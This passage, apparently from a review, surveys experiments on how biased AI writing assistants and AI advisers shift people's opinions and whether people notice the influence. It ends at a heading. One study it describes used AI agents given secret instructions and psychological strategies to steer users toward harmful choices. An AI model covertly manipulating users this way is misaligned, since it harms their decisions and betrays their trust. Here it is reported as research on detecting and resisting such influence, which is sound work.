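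Bhat and colleagues, who recorded P7's denial in their interviews, also reanalysed the logs of 1,291 of the 2023 sessions. They found little sign that people rushed the task. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group. Suggestions were on their screens for 109 to 112 seconds, compared with 72 seconds in a simulation of when suggestions would have appeared during the control group's pauses. From the difference, Bhat and colleagues conclude that people with an assistant spent at least 37 seconds, out of about four minutes, evaluating its text.

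The same logs show how the assistant affected what people wrote about. Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as bullying or contact with friends and family. In the group with the critical assistant, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text, and people had typed about half of that text themselves. Across all topics, people who had seen a suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it. For the words they typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

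These ratios probably overstate the assistant's effect. The model continued what writers had already typed, so someone who had begun to write about bullying would get suggestions about bullying. Comparing the two assistants avoids this problem because writers were randomly assigned to them, and people wrote more about benefits with one and more about harms with the other. P7 took rejecting some suggestions as a sign of not having been influenced, but a rejected suggestion can still bring up a topic that the writer then covers in their own words.

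Participants might also have guessed the study's purpose and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. To make this less likely, Jakesch and colleagues did not put the main survey question straight after the essay. When asked what they thought the study was for, only about 14% of participants mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. The researchers add that most participants did not notice the assistant's stance or think that it had affected their argument, so they had no reason to tailor their answers. This argument relies on participants' self-knowledge, which the researchers otherwise doubt, but the 14% figure is reassuring without it.

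### What the writers noticed

At the end of the experiment, people who had an assistant rated two statements about it. Jakesch and colleagues report the ratings separately for those whose view matched the assistant's and those whose didn't.

| Participant's own view | Said the suggestions were not "reasonable and balanced" | Said the assistant "inspired or changed my thinking and argument" |
|---|---|---|
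| Same as the assistant's | 10% | 34% |
| Opposed to the assistant's | 30% | about 20% |

Even among people who disagreed with the assistant, more than half called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants were often unaware of both the assistant's opinion and its influence.

This conclusion about awareness of bias is fair but somewhat too strong. Anyone who chose the middle of the scale counts as not having noticed the bias. Also, more than a third of the model's completions of half-written sentences did not clearly support its side, so participants who mostly used the assistant to finish their own sentences may have seen fairly balanced suggestions and could reasonably have called it balanced.

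The statement about influence is harder to interpret because it combines "inspired" with "changed" and refers to both thinking and argument. A writer who borrowed two points for the essay but kept the same opinion could not answer it accurately. This may be why people reported more influence when the assistant agreed with them, although it had less of their opinion to change. They had accepted more of its suggestions, so they may have been thinking of the essay when they answered. Jakesch and colleagues also did not ask whether participants felt free or in control, so their results cannot show how perceived autonomy relates to measured influence.

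The researchers' method of sorting people into the two rows is also a problem, because it relied on what participants remembered thinking before the task, and using an assistant had distorted those memories. If a critic of social media came to approve of it while writing with the favourable assistant, and then remembered having approved all along, the table would count this person among those who agreed with the assistant from the start. The top row may therefore include some of the people the assistant influenced most. Jakesch and colleagues call the measure imperfect, and the only real remedy is to record opinions well before the experiment.

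### A larger study with opinions on record

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and three others did this in the second of their two preregistered experiments. They published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the methods and quotes Williams-Ceci on the findings.

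In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about the use of standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant based on GPT-3.5, which suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group had no assistant but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that included questions on unrelated topics, to hide which topic was being studied.

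People who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group on a scale from 1 to 5, a difference of almost an eighth of the range. According to Science News, 1 meant "no", 3 meant "not sure" and 5 meant "yes" in these studies.

The assistant also had a stronger effect than the fixed list. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that its influence comes partly from leading people to put biased viewpoints into their own writing. That fits self-perception theory and the larger attitude changes in people who had to argue for an opinion. Attention is another possible explanation, since a reader can skim a list, whereas suggestions keep appearing where the writer is looking and fit the sentence in progress. The comparison shows that the way the arguments reached people mattered, but it doesn't separate the effect of writing from the effect of extra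 attention.

About 30% of the participants accepted none of the suggested words, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci thinks just seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift attitudes. These participants may instead have put the assistant's points in their own words, as some writers seem to do, judging by the 2023 logs. In either case, counting accepted suggestions would not measure the assistant's influence on them.

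The second experiment had 1,097 participants, who stated their opinions weeks before they wrote anything. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, took a liberal position on some topics and a conservative one on others. Participants who used it moved from their earlier answers toward its position, while the control group did not. Since the researchers had recorded the earlier answers, distorted memories could not have produced this result. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, adds that opinions shifted in the essays as well as in the survey.

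The answers about awareness were similar to those from 2023. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Dolan reports that most participants denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

### Warnings that did not help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues suspected that the assistant could influence people because they did not notice its bias. So in the second experiment, they told some participants about the bias before the writing task and others right after it. Neither message reduced the shift, and Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped".

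This result shows that people can be aware of a bias and still be influenced by it. If their views had shifted only because they missed the slant, pointing it out should have reduced the shift. The result also counts against the idea that participants were trying to please the researchers, since a warning about bias is a fairly clear hint to resist. It doesn't show that people were helpless, because someone may take the warning seriously, reconsider the arguments and still find them good. Whether that counts as a loss of independent judgment is a separate question.

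Warnings have worked much better in conversations with chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a chatbot that tried to change their views. A short warning beforehand that such models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side cut the change in attitudes by 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference.

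Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that a chatbot's influence depended on what people were told about it. In their experiment with 1,500 British adults, the chatbot moved participants by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when they saw no notice and by 13.1 points when a label said they were dealing with an AI, which nearly everyone already knew. The shift fell to 6.3 points when the notice also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them and quoted those instructions. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who saw disclosures of manipulation during the chat shifted 78% less than a control group.

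Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings about writing assistants would also work if they appeared alongside the biased suggestions. The DISARM result somewhat supports this idea, but timing can't be the whole explanation, because the notice in Orchinik and Rand's experiments worked even though it came before the conversation. The difference may lie in who makes the argument. People who chat with a persuasive bot can discount its arguments. Writers who use an assistant end up with the argument in their own essay, partly in their own words, and a warning about the assistant gives them little reason to distrust what they have just written. None of these experiments tried the same warning in both settings, so differences in topic, model or wording could also be responsible.

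Williams-Ceci and colleagues could also have missed a modest benefit from warnings, because they divided 1,097 participants among several conditions. In the smaller of Orchinik and Rand's two studies, which had 1,216 participants, the general warning reduced attitude change by an estimated 3.2 points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.5 points to practically zero. Their other study, which had 1,992 participants, found a clear benefit. The result from Williams-Ceci and colleagues is therefore good evidence that a warning does not remove a writing assistant's influence, but weaker evidence that it has no effect.

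### How far the findings reach

Both teams deliberately gave their assistants a strong bias. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to know what such a system could do, and they expect most deployed assistants to have less definite opinions. But participants used the assistant only once, while a person may use a real one every day for years, so the effect in ordinary life could be smaller or larger. The experiments used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are all much older than the models people write with in late 2026.

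The participants wrote online for a small payment and had little at stake. In the 2023 sample, all lived in the United States, six in ten leaned liberal and 57% had at least a bachelor's degree. Jakesch and colleagues also chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. The later study partly addresses this limitation because its topics included the death penalty, on which many people have made up their minds.

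Little is known about how long the effect lasts. Both teams measured opinions soon after the essay. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change in their participants' opinions was probably temporary but did not test this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite experiments in which conversations with a chatbot changed attitudes for weeks, but a conversation meant to persuade may leave a stronger impression than a few suggested sentences.

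### Were the people who denied it wrong?

Both teams describe most of their participants as unaware of the influence. The experiments show that the groups' views shifted, and the questionnaires show that most participants did not report being influenced. Both findings can be true even if every individual report is accurate.

In the 2023 survey, 35% of the control group called social media good for society, compared with 45% of the group with the favourable assistant. With about 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 4 to 16 percentage points. A gap of 10 points could arise if as few as one in ten people with the favourable assistant gave a different answer from the one they would have given alone. Between 20% and 34% of people with an assistant said that it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. This group could include everyone whose answer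 changed, in which case everyone who denied being influenced was right, at least about their survey answer.

The survey results imply that at least one in ten people shifted their opinions, but more may have. Some could have shifted toward the assistant while others shifted away, which would partly cancel out in the results. Someone could also have become less sure of an opinion without changing their answer. Because the minimum is so low, the survey alone cannot show that any particular denial of influence was wrong, or even that some of the denials must have been.

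Some participants probably missed an effect on their essays, even if they were right about their opinions. The favourable assistant raised the average essay score by 0.29. Turning one sentence of a five-sentence essay from critical to favourable raises its score by 0.4, so if each influenced writer changed one sentence this way, about 73% of the writers must have been influenced. If each changed two, the figure is 36%, which is still slightly above the highest share who reported influence. Everyone who denied an effect on their argument could have been right only if the assistant changed a few essays drastically, which seems unlikely because most people wrote most of their sentences themselves.

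The shift of nearly half a point in the later study also makes the denials less plausible. If every influenced person moved by one point, nearly half of the participants must have moved, and if they moved by two points, about a quarter must have. Since most participants denied any influence, some of those who moved probably denied it too, but these figures don't prove that.

To settle this, researchers would need to know how much people who deny being influenced changed their opinions. If they changed them as much as everyone else did, their denials are no evidence that they weren't influenced, but if they didn't change them at all, people know more about their own opinions than either team suggests.

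Comparing the opinions of only those participants who denied influence with the control group's loses the benefit of random assignment. Random assignment made the full groups similar, but participants answer the question about influence after using the assistant, and their answers depend partly on their initial opinions. In the 2023 study, people were more likely to deny influence if the assistant had opposed their view.

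Suppose, for example, that 200 people write with the favourable assistant and 200 with the critical one. In each group, 100 people approve of social media and 100 disapprove, and the assistant changes nobody's mind. Suppose also that people report influence at the rates found in 2023, 34% when the assistant agrees with them and 20% when it doesn't, and that everyone else denies it.

| Assistant | Deniers who approve of social media | Deniers who disapprove | Share of deniers who approve |
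|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 66 | 80 | 45% |
| Critical | 80 | 66 | 55% |

Among people who denied being influenced, those with the favourable assistant look ten points less positive than those with the critical one, although neither assistant changed anyone's opinion. If the assistants had created a ten-point gap in the other direction, the two gaps could cancel out, and an analyst who found no difference might wrongly conclude that the denials were accurate.

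The same caution applies to the finding about people who accepted no suggestions, since they too selected themselves into that group after the experiment began, but here the likely bias makes the finding more convincing. In 2023, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If that was also true in the testing experiment, those who accepted none were more sceptical of testing than average from the start. Their views would then have been further than average from the assistant's position if it had had no effect on them.

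Opinions recorded in advance would also help test people's denials that the assistant influenced them. Researchers could check whether participants who denied influence in the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues had moved from their earlier answers, separately for people who started at different points on the scale. The control group did not drift, so clear movement toward the assistant's position would suggest that many of the denials were wrong. It would not be conclusive, because the control group never used the assistant, so researchers cannot identify which of its members would have denied being influenced.

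Jakesch and colleagues report how many people denied being influenced but not how far those people's opinions shifted. Their data are public, but Bhat and colleagues' reanalysis looked at topics, not at whether people denied being influenced. For the 2026 study, Dolan and Scientific American both report the shift among people who used none of the suggested text, but not among people who denied being influenced.

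Another approach is to have each person make several decisions and randomly assign the AI's position on each one. Researchers can then compare what people report with a series of their choices, as in the psychological experiments in which people's accounts of their decisions were fairly accurate. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this design in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 data analysts, whose AI agent leaned toward a randomly chosen option on each of five judgment calls.

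## Experiments comparing reported and measured influence of AI advice

The co-writing studies measured self-reported influence with a single, ambiguous item. Six other studies measured an AI's effect on people's judgments and also recorded what those people reported about it, in some cases with a much clearer question. In three, people seemed to underreport the influence. In the other three, people reported more influence where there was more, at least roughly and on average.

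### Reports that fell short

Many Amazon product pages carry an AI-written summary of the customer reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how much these summaries influence shoppers. They asked 278 US adults to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, participants first saw Amazon's description. Half then read the AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the others read the reviews first. After each step, participants rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it on five-point scales.

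Wang and colleagues rewrote Amazon's real summaries by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each. On average, people's feelings about a product moved 0.64 points in the summary's direction right after they read it. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, and summaries had much more effect when they came before the reviews.

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they were. Wang and colleagues checked whether people ranked the summary or the reviews higher, and whether the one ranked higher had also moved their ratings more.

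| Outcome | Ranking matched the more influential source | Ranking understated the AI summary | Ranking overstated the AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of buying | 67.4% | 27.8% | 4.8% |
| Feelings about the product | 66.2% | 28.3% | 5.5% |

Participants' rankings matched the measured influence in two thirds of cases, but someone without any self-knowledge could have done about as well by always ranking the reviews above the summary. Participants ranked the summary higher in only 15.6% of cases. For the likelihood of buying, they were wrong to do so in 4.8% of cases and right in about 11%. They understated the summary's influence in another 27.8%, which suggests that the summary was the more influential source in about 39% of cases. Always ranking the reviews higher would therefore have matched about 61% of the time. Wang and colleagues put the summary ahead in only 27% to 28% of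 cases, and on that figure always ranking the reviews higher would have been more accurate than the participants were.

The correlations are better evidence that people knew something about what had influenced them. Participants tended to rank a source higher when it had shifted their judgments more, but the correlations were only between 0.22 and 0.25. The scales were so coarse that these correlations would have been low even if everyone had perfect insight.

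A more basic problem is that a helpfulness ranking isn't a report of influence. Suppose a shopper reads a favourable summary of the camera and raises their rating by a point, then reads four favourable reviews and leaves the rating alone. By the researchers' measure, all the influence came from the summary, but the shopper could reasonably call the reviews more helpful if they trusted the summary only because the reviews confirmed it. This could have happened often, because when the summary and the reviews agreed, the reviews left people's feelings about the product unchanged in 43% of cases.

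Some participants may also have ranked the sources by general preference rather than by memory of what changed their rating. One wrote, "I listen to people over AI". Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries. The lopsided errors fit that conclusion, but they also fit a general preference for human reviews. The researchers had not planned this analysis and treat it as exploratory.

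Influence can also build up over many small judgments. In the first experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition model on these answers. The model exaggerated the bias and classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

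A new group of people did the task alone and then did 300 more trials with this model. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about a third of the trials in which the AI disagreed, compared with 4% in a separate test without a partner. Glickman and Sharot were more interested in the answers people gave before seeing the AI's. Participants called 49.9% of the sets more sad when they worked alone. In their initial answers with the AI, this rose to 56.3% on average and to 61.4% by the end. They had learned the AI's bias and were applying it before seeing its answers.

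In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people's bias grew when they saw an AI's answers, but not when they saw answers from other humans. When the researchers told people that the AI's answers came from a human, the bias still grew, but by less.

Glickman and Sharot report, from experiments with 1,401 people, that participants were often unaware of how much the AI influenced them. They think this made people more susceptible to its influence. The face task suggests how someone could misjudge the influence. Participants who switch an answer after the AI disagrees can notice and remember the switch. They have no similar event to notice when their first answers change gradually, because each one is a judgment about new faces. Someone who thought only of the switches would describe that influence accurately but miss the gradual change in first answers.

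In Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 233 participants considered three hypothetical decisions, either about money, such as what to buy, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again. One group had a neutral agent, and a second had an agent with secret instructions to steer them toward a harmful option. A third group had an agent with the same kind of hidden aim and a set of psychological strategies for pursuing it.

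| Decisions and agent | Cases in which people switched to a harmful option | People who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | People who found the agent helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, neutral | 28.3% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Money, hidden aim | 61.4% | 13.2% | 86.8% |
| Money, hidden aim and strategies | 59.6% | 28.9% | 78.9% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 2.5% | 87.1% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 42.3% | 8.1% | 86.4% |
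| Emotional, hidden aim and strategies | 41.5% | 9.7% | 75.6% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful switches in financial decisions, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the agent that had a hidden aim, but the gap is large in both sets.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation, but the figures don't establish this. The researchers never asked participants whether they suspected anything, so the percentages count only people who raised the matter unprompted in their feedback. The true share who noticed could be much higher. The groups were also small, with about 39 people in each, so 13.2% is about five people. Hardly anyone with a neutral agent mentioned an ulterior motive, which suggests that most participants who mentioned one had detected a real one.

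The high helpfulness ratings are weak evidence that people were unaware of the bias, since a person can find an assistant useful and still distrust its motives. Someone who suspects a motive is aware of bias but hasn't reported being influenced. The study shows that agents with a hidden aim moved many people toward bad options and that few of them volunteered a suspicion, but it can't show how many would have admitted to being influenced.

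### Reports that rose with influence

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked about influence directly. Their 240 participants, all US adults who had invested in the stock market, ranked three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. The researchers used real market data and supplied arguments for and against each company, so that any order was defensible. Participants then discussed their ranking with an AI, which argued for one of the six possible orders, and ranked the companies again. The researchers rotated through the six orders regardless of the participant's first ranking.

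For half of the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their circumstances. It received details such as their age, occupation, income, household and values, and had to connect every reply to at least one fact about their life. The other participants received the same evidence without the personal framing. Rahman and colleagues also varied whether the AI matched its way of talking to the participant's personality, but this had no reliable effect on rankings or perceived influence.

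The share of participants who changed their ranking was 35.0% without tailoring and 59.2% with it. Of the 113 people who changed their ranking across the whole study, only one ended up further from the AI's order than they had started. If people had only been having second thoughts, they would have moved away from the AI's order about as often as toward it, so the AI clearly had an effect even without tailoring.

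After the second ranking, participants rated how much they agreed that the AI had influenced their final decision, that it had affected their ranking, and that they had considered it in deciding. Average agreement across the three statements was 4.46 out of 7 without tailoring and 5.20 with it (d = 0.41). Tailoring also moved participants' rankings about 0.3 standard deviations closer to the AI's. The reported and measured effects were therefore in the same direction and broadly similar in size.

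Tailoring the advice did not detectably change seven other ratings: the AI's likeability, its intelligence, the quality of its answers, belief that its ranking was right, trust in its competence, trust in its morals, and willingness to use it again. The result for likeability was inconclusive. For the other six, a difference larger than 0.4 standard deviations is unlikely, though the researchers chose that limit after seeing the data. A company that collected only these ratings would not have detected that tailoring changed people's decisions.

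Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company. Their ratings shifted toward the AI's top choice and away from its last choice by about the same amount without tailoring (27.4 points) as with it (27.6 points). Perceived influence therefore rose along with changes in rankings, but not with changes in these ratings. Whether people's reports track the AI's influence can depend on which outcome researchers compare them with.

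In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 participants judge 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions from online debates. For each statement, participants marked their belief on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI response and marked their belief again. They then rated, also from 0 to 100, how much the AI had influenced their final decision.

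The AI's responses differed in how many facts and sources they cited and in how confident they sounded. Low-confidence responses contained hedges such as "might", high-confidence ones contained words such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence ones had neither. Wu and colleagues defined belief shift as the number of points a person moved toward the AI's side. For example, a move from 40 to 55 is a shift of 15 if the AI supports the claim and −15 if the AI opposes it.

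| Condition | Average belief shift | Average perceived influence |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| Medium confidence | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| High confidence | 13.2 | 61.9 |
| Factual claims | 15.4 | 66.6 |
| Opinions | 10.9 | 54.5 |

The conditions ranked in the same order on both measures. More detailed responses also produced larger shifts and slightly higher reported influence, 62.0 compared with 59.1.

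Reported and measured influence differed in some cases. In a statistical model that adjusted for other factors, high-confidence responses scored higher than medium-confidence ones on perceived influence but lower on belief shift. People also reported more influence from high-confidence responses than from hedged ones, though the high-confidence responses were no more likely to make them switch sides. An assertive tone may make an AI seem somewhat more influential than it is.

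Comparing facts with opinions is also harder to interpret than comparing tones, because it involves different statements. The AI was always correct on the factual claims, and participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 80% after they read its answers. Much of the influence they reported on these claims came from learning the right answer.

In the third study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) recruited 228 US critical care physicians. Each physician treated four to six difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, deciding how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers randomly assigned each physician an AI that gave a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider or a few options to avoid. Each physician also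 treated one randomly chosen case without advice, for comparison.

After each case, the physicians indicated which of eight kinds of influence the AI had on their thinking. Those who received a single recommendation were more likely than the others to report that it gave them an initial plan and that it made them second-guess their own plan. They were also more likely to report reassessing the patient, but that difference could be due to chance.

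Their decisions only partly matched these reports. Physicians given a single recommendation chose that treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians treating the same cases. Physicians given options to consider chose one of the listed treatments in 38.5% of cases, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians. The second increase is larger in percentage points (23 compared with 19), even though this group reported less influence. But the single recommendation had a larger proportional effect, more than tripling the rate at which physicians chose the treatment. The two increases are also hard to compare because a list of two or three treatments is easier to match than a single one.

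Counting how often physicians followed the advice also does not capture the influence that many of them described. When the single recommendation was poor, 38.8% of choices were one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different decision about drugs, compared with 25.5% among unaided physicians. Chance could explain this difference. Overall, physicians with a single recommendation chose a treatment that an expert panel rated among the best in 56.3% of cases. They would have chosen one in only 31.8% of cases if they had always followed the recommendation.

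Sivaraman and colleagues think that advice that conflicted with the physicians' own view led them to reconsider the case and adapt the advice. One physician wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". If this explanation is right, the reports of second-guessing were accurate, and measuring whether people follow advice is too crude to detect it. But the evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing groups of physicians, and the 56.3% for those who received the advice was not reliably better than the 47.1% for unaided physicians.

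The AI's usability ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of advice, but the quality of decisions did. As in the stock study, a general rating of the system gave little indication of how it had affected people's judgments.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference between the two groups of studies comes from what the researchers asked. The stock study shows this most clearly, because the same participants answered one question about the AI's influence and seven about its qualities after the same conversation. The effect of tailoring appeared only in their answers about influence. Wang and colleagues asked only which source was helpful, and Sabour and colleagues relied on ratings of helpfulness and unprompted comments. Their participants might have reported the influence more accurately if asked how much the summary or the agent had changed their choice.

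The kind of influence probably matters too. In the stock, belief and sepsis studies, the AI usually took a visible position that people could compare with their own. The bias that participants absorbed in the face task came with no such position, and neither does the first impression that a review summary creates. This fits the earlier research on self-knowledge, in which people did best with influences they could see and name. People can also notice framing if it is obvious enough. Tailoring changed only how the AI presented its case, but the tailored advice mentioned people's jobs and incomes. Participants rated how tailored the advice seemed at an average of 5.57 out of 7 with tailoring and 3.39 without it.

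People who can see the advice they are given may still report its influence inaccurately. The agents with a hidden aim also openly advised people which option to choose, but concealed their reason. A person in that study could have known exactly which suggestion changed their mind without knowing that the agent was working against them.

Another difference, which has received less attention, is whether participants could see their original answers. In the stock study, the screen showed the participant's original ranking beside the AI's throughout the conversation. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the slider still showed the participant's first answer when they gave the second. People who were then asked about the AI's influence could look at how far their answers had moved. That takes no special insight into one's own mind, and an onlooker with the same screen could have made a similar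 estimate.

People who write an essay with an AI assistant usually have no record of what they thought beforehand, and their memory of it is unreliable. The better reports may therefore be better largely because participants could see their earlier answer on the screen. Researchers could test this by hiding the earlier answer from a random half of participants. If that half's reports were less accurate, showing people their earlier position would be a simple way to improve self-reports.

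### How well calibrated the reports are

Individual reports can be wrong even when the averages agree. Suppose 100 people get ordinary advice and another 100 get tailored advice. In the first group, the AI changes 35 people's choices and 35 people report being influenced. In the second group, both numbers are 59, so reported and measured influence rise by the same amount. But in the first group, the 35 people who reported influence could be entirely different from the 35 whose choices changed. In the second, the two sets of 59 could have as few as 18 people in common.

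One result from the stock study suggests that individuals' reports of the AI's influence were well short of perfectly accurate. People whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved further toward it (a correlation of 0.40), but they reported hardly any more influence than others did (a correlation of 0.12, which could be due to chance). If each person's report had closely followed how far they moved, the second correlation should have been noticeably higher.

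Some of this gap may be legitimate. Thirty-five participants already had the same ranking as the AI, so they could not move closer to it. The AI could still have made them surer of their choice, and they would have been right to report that. The reports also gave some indication of who was susceptible. Less experienced investors reported more influence than more experienced ones, with average ratings of 5.14 and 4.29. They also tended to move further toward the AI, although the difference in movement was not reliable once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

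The three studies with higher reports also can't show whether people overestimate or underestimate influence in absolute terms, because the reports and the measurements use different units. A perceived influence of 60 out of 100 isn't four times a belief shift of 15 points, and it doesn't indicate which way the person's belief moved. In 19% of judgments in the study by Wu and colleagues, people moved away from the AI's actual position, often because they had misread it. They could truthfully report a strong influence, but their movement would lower the average belief shift.

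A stricter test would measure self-reported influence in the same unit as the outcome. Researchers could, for example, ask participants where they would have set the slider without the AI's answer, and subtract this from where they did set it. The average difference would be an estimate of influence that could be compared directly with the result of a randomised experiment. Cash and Oppenheimer did something similar when they asked for percentage weights in the school studies.

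Wu and colleagues' design comes close to testing whether individuals report AI influence accurately, because every participant made 24 judgments and reported on each one. If people can tell when an AI has influenced them, they should report more influence on the statements where their beliefs shifted most. This test would still be imperfect, because people sometimes revise an answer on a second look without any help. Including a few statements with no AI response would show how often that happens.

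### Noticing an influence without resisting it

In the stock study, participants who received tailored advice noticed the tailoring and reported more influence, but still changed their rankings more often. Rahman and colleagues conclude that people can recognise an influence without resisting it. The co-writing experiment is consistent with this, since warnings about bias failed to reduce the shift in attitudes.

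In the hidden-aim study's decisions about money, people mentioned an ulterior motive about twice as often when the agent had added strategies as when it did not, yet they switched to harmful options almost equally often. Their suspicion may have done nothing to protect them. Alternatively, the strategies may have made the agent more persuasive, with the extra suspicion cancelling this out.

Participants in the stock study had little reason to resist the AI's influence. Any ranking was defensible, and the AI occasionally reminded them that the decision was theirs. The researchers did not reveal until the end that they had chosen the AI's ranking in advance. A participant could notice the AI's influence and welcome it if they thought it had made a good point about how much risk someone on their income should take. The result would be more worrying if people had wanted to resist and failed,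 but the study did not ask whether they wanted to.

Rahman and colleagues also argue that doubting the advice did not stop people from being influenced by it. Participants who began further from the AI's ranking were less likely to think it was right (a correlation of −0.23), but they moved further toward it. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because people who start further away have more room to move. When the researchers measured movement as a fraction of the available distance, the starting point made no clear difference. Also, a person who starts with the opposite ranking and moves halfway toward the AI's still partly disagrees with it, so it makes sense that they would rate it lower than someone who had agreed all along.

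The conclusion is also limited because participants rated the AI's influence only after giving their second ranking. Some may have known that the AI was swaying them as it happened, while others may have realised it only when they read the question and saw that their ranking had changed, too late to resist. The study therefore shows that a group can be both more aware of an influence and more affected by it, but not what people do when they notice an influence before they decide. To test that, researchers would have to prompt a random half of participants to consider the AI's influence before the final ranking, and see whether they changed their rankings less than the rest.

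## Trials of measures meant to protect users' judgment

Warnings did not protect people who wrote with a biased assistant, and the investors who reported more influence from an AI also changed their decisions more often. Other researchers have tried training users in advance or redesigning the assistant so that users think before they accept its advice. They can judge such a measure by what people do or by how people rate the experience, and the design that does best by one standard doesn't always do best by the other.

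### Playing the part of a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) taught people about language models by having them play the part of one in training. Their tutorial takes about 15 minutes and follows three stages of real training. Players first predict the next word of a text, then answer questions by imitating sample answers, and finally choose the better of two acceptable answers. A running score shows how well the "model" is learning. Some exercises concern persuasion. For example, players produce messages urging someone to lose weight, and learn how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details.

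The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then dealt with one of three AI agents. One agent asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means, without naming a cause. The third helped people book a hotel in New York and promoted some hotels by marking them "Featured". Participants knew they would not lose any real money, but the researchers asked them to act as if they would.

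| Agent | Got its way, video group | Got its way, tutorial group | Autonomy rating, video group | Autonomy rating, tutorial group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 75.9% | 69.2% | 5.61 | 5.62 |
| Money, no cause | 32.4% | 26.2% | 6.15 | 6.29 |
| Hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% | 5.11 | 5.53 |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% | 5.58 | 5.79 |

After adjusting for the scenario and people's backgrounds, Fan and colleagues found that the tutorial cut the odds of persuasion by 42%. The p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tutorial did nothing, was .045, just below the usual cutoff of .05. Without the adjustments, the 95% confidence interval for the 11-point gap just includes zero, and none of the three scenarios showed a reliable effect by itself.

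Less persuasion also doesn't always mean better judgment. Donations to the charity fell slightly along with payments to the agent that had no cause, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may build a general resistance to persuasion. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 on average, compared with $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43, compared with $61). That could be a sign of discernment, but only 11 people in each group paid that agent.

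After deciding, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether their decision "was based on my own judgment rather than on the agent's influence". Fan and colleagues call this perceived user autonomy, although the second half of the statement is about perceived influence. The answer labels in their appendix run from "very ineffective" to "very effective", which doesn't fit the statement. If participants saw those labels, some may have been unsure what a high number meant.

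The average rating was 5.58 without the tutorial and 5.79 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .18), so this rating alone would have shown no clear benefit. The persuasiveness ratings could have been more misleading, because people who had taken the tutorial found the hotel agent more persuasive than the video group did (5.23 compared with 4.44), even though they chose its featured hotels less often. Before meeting the agents, participants also rated how well they notice AI's influence on their everyday decisions and how well they can prevent it. The tutorial did not detectably raise either rating.

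### What the missing difference means

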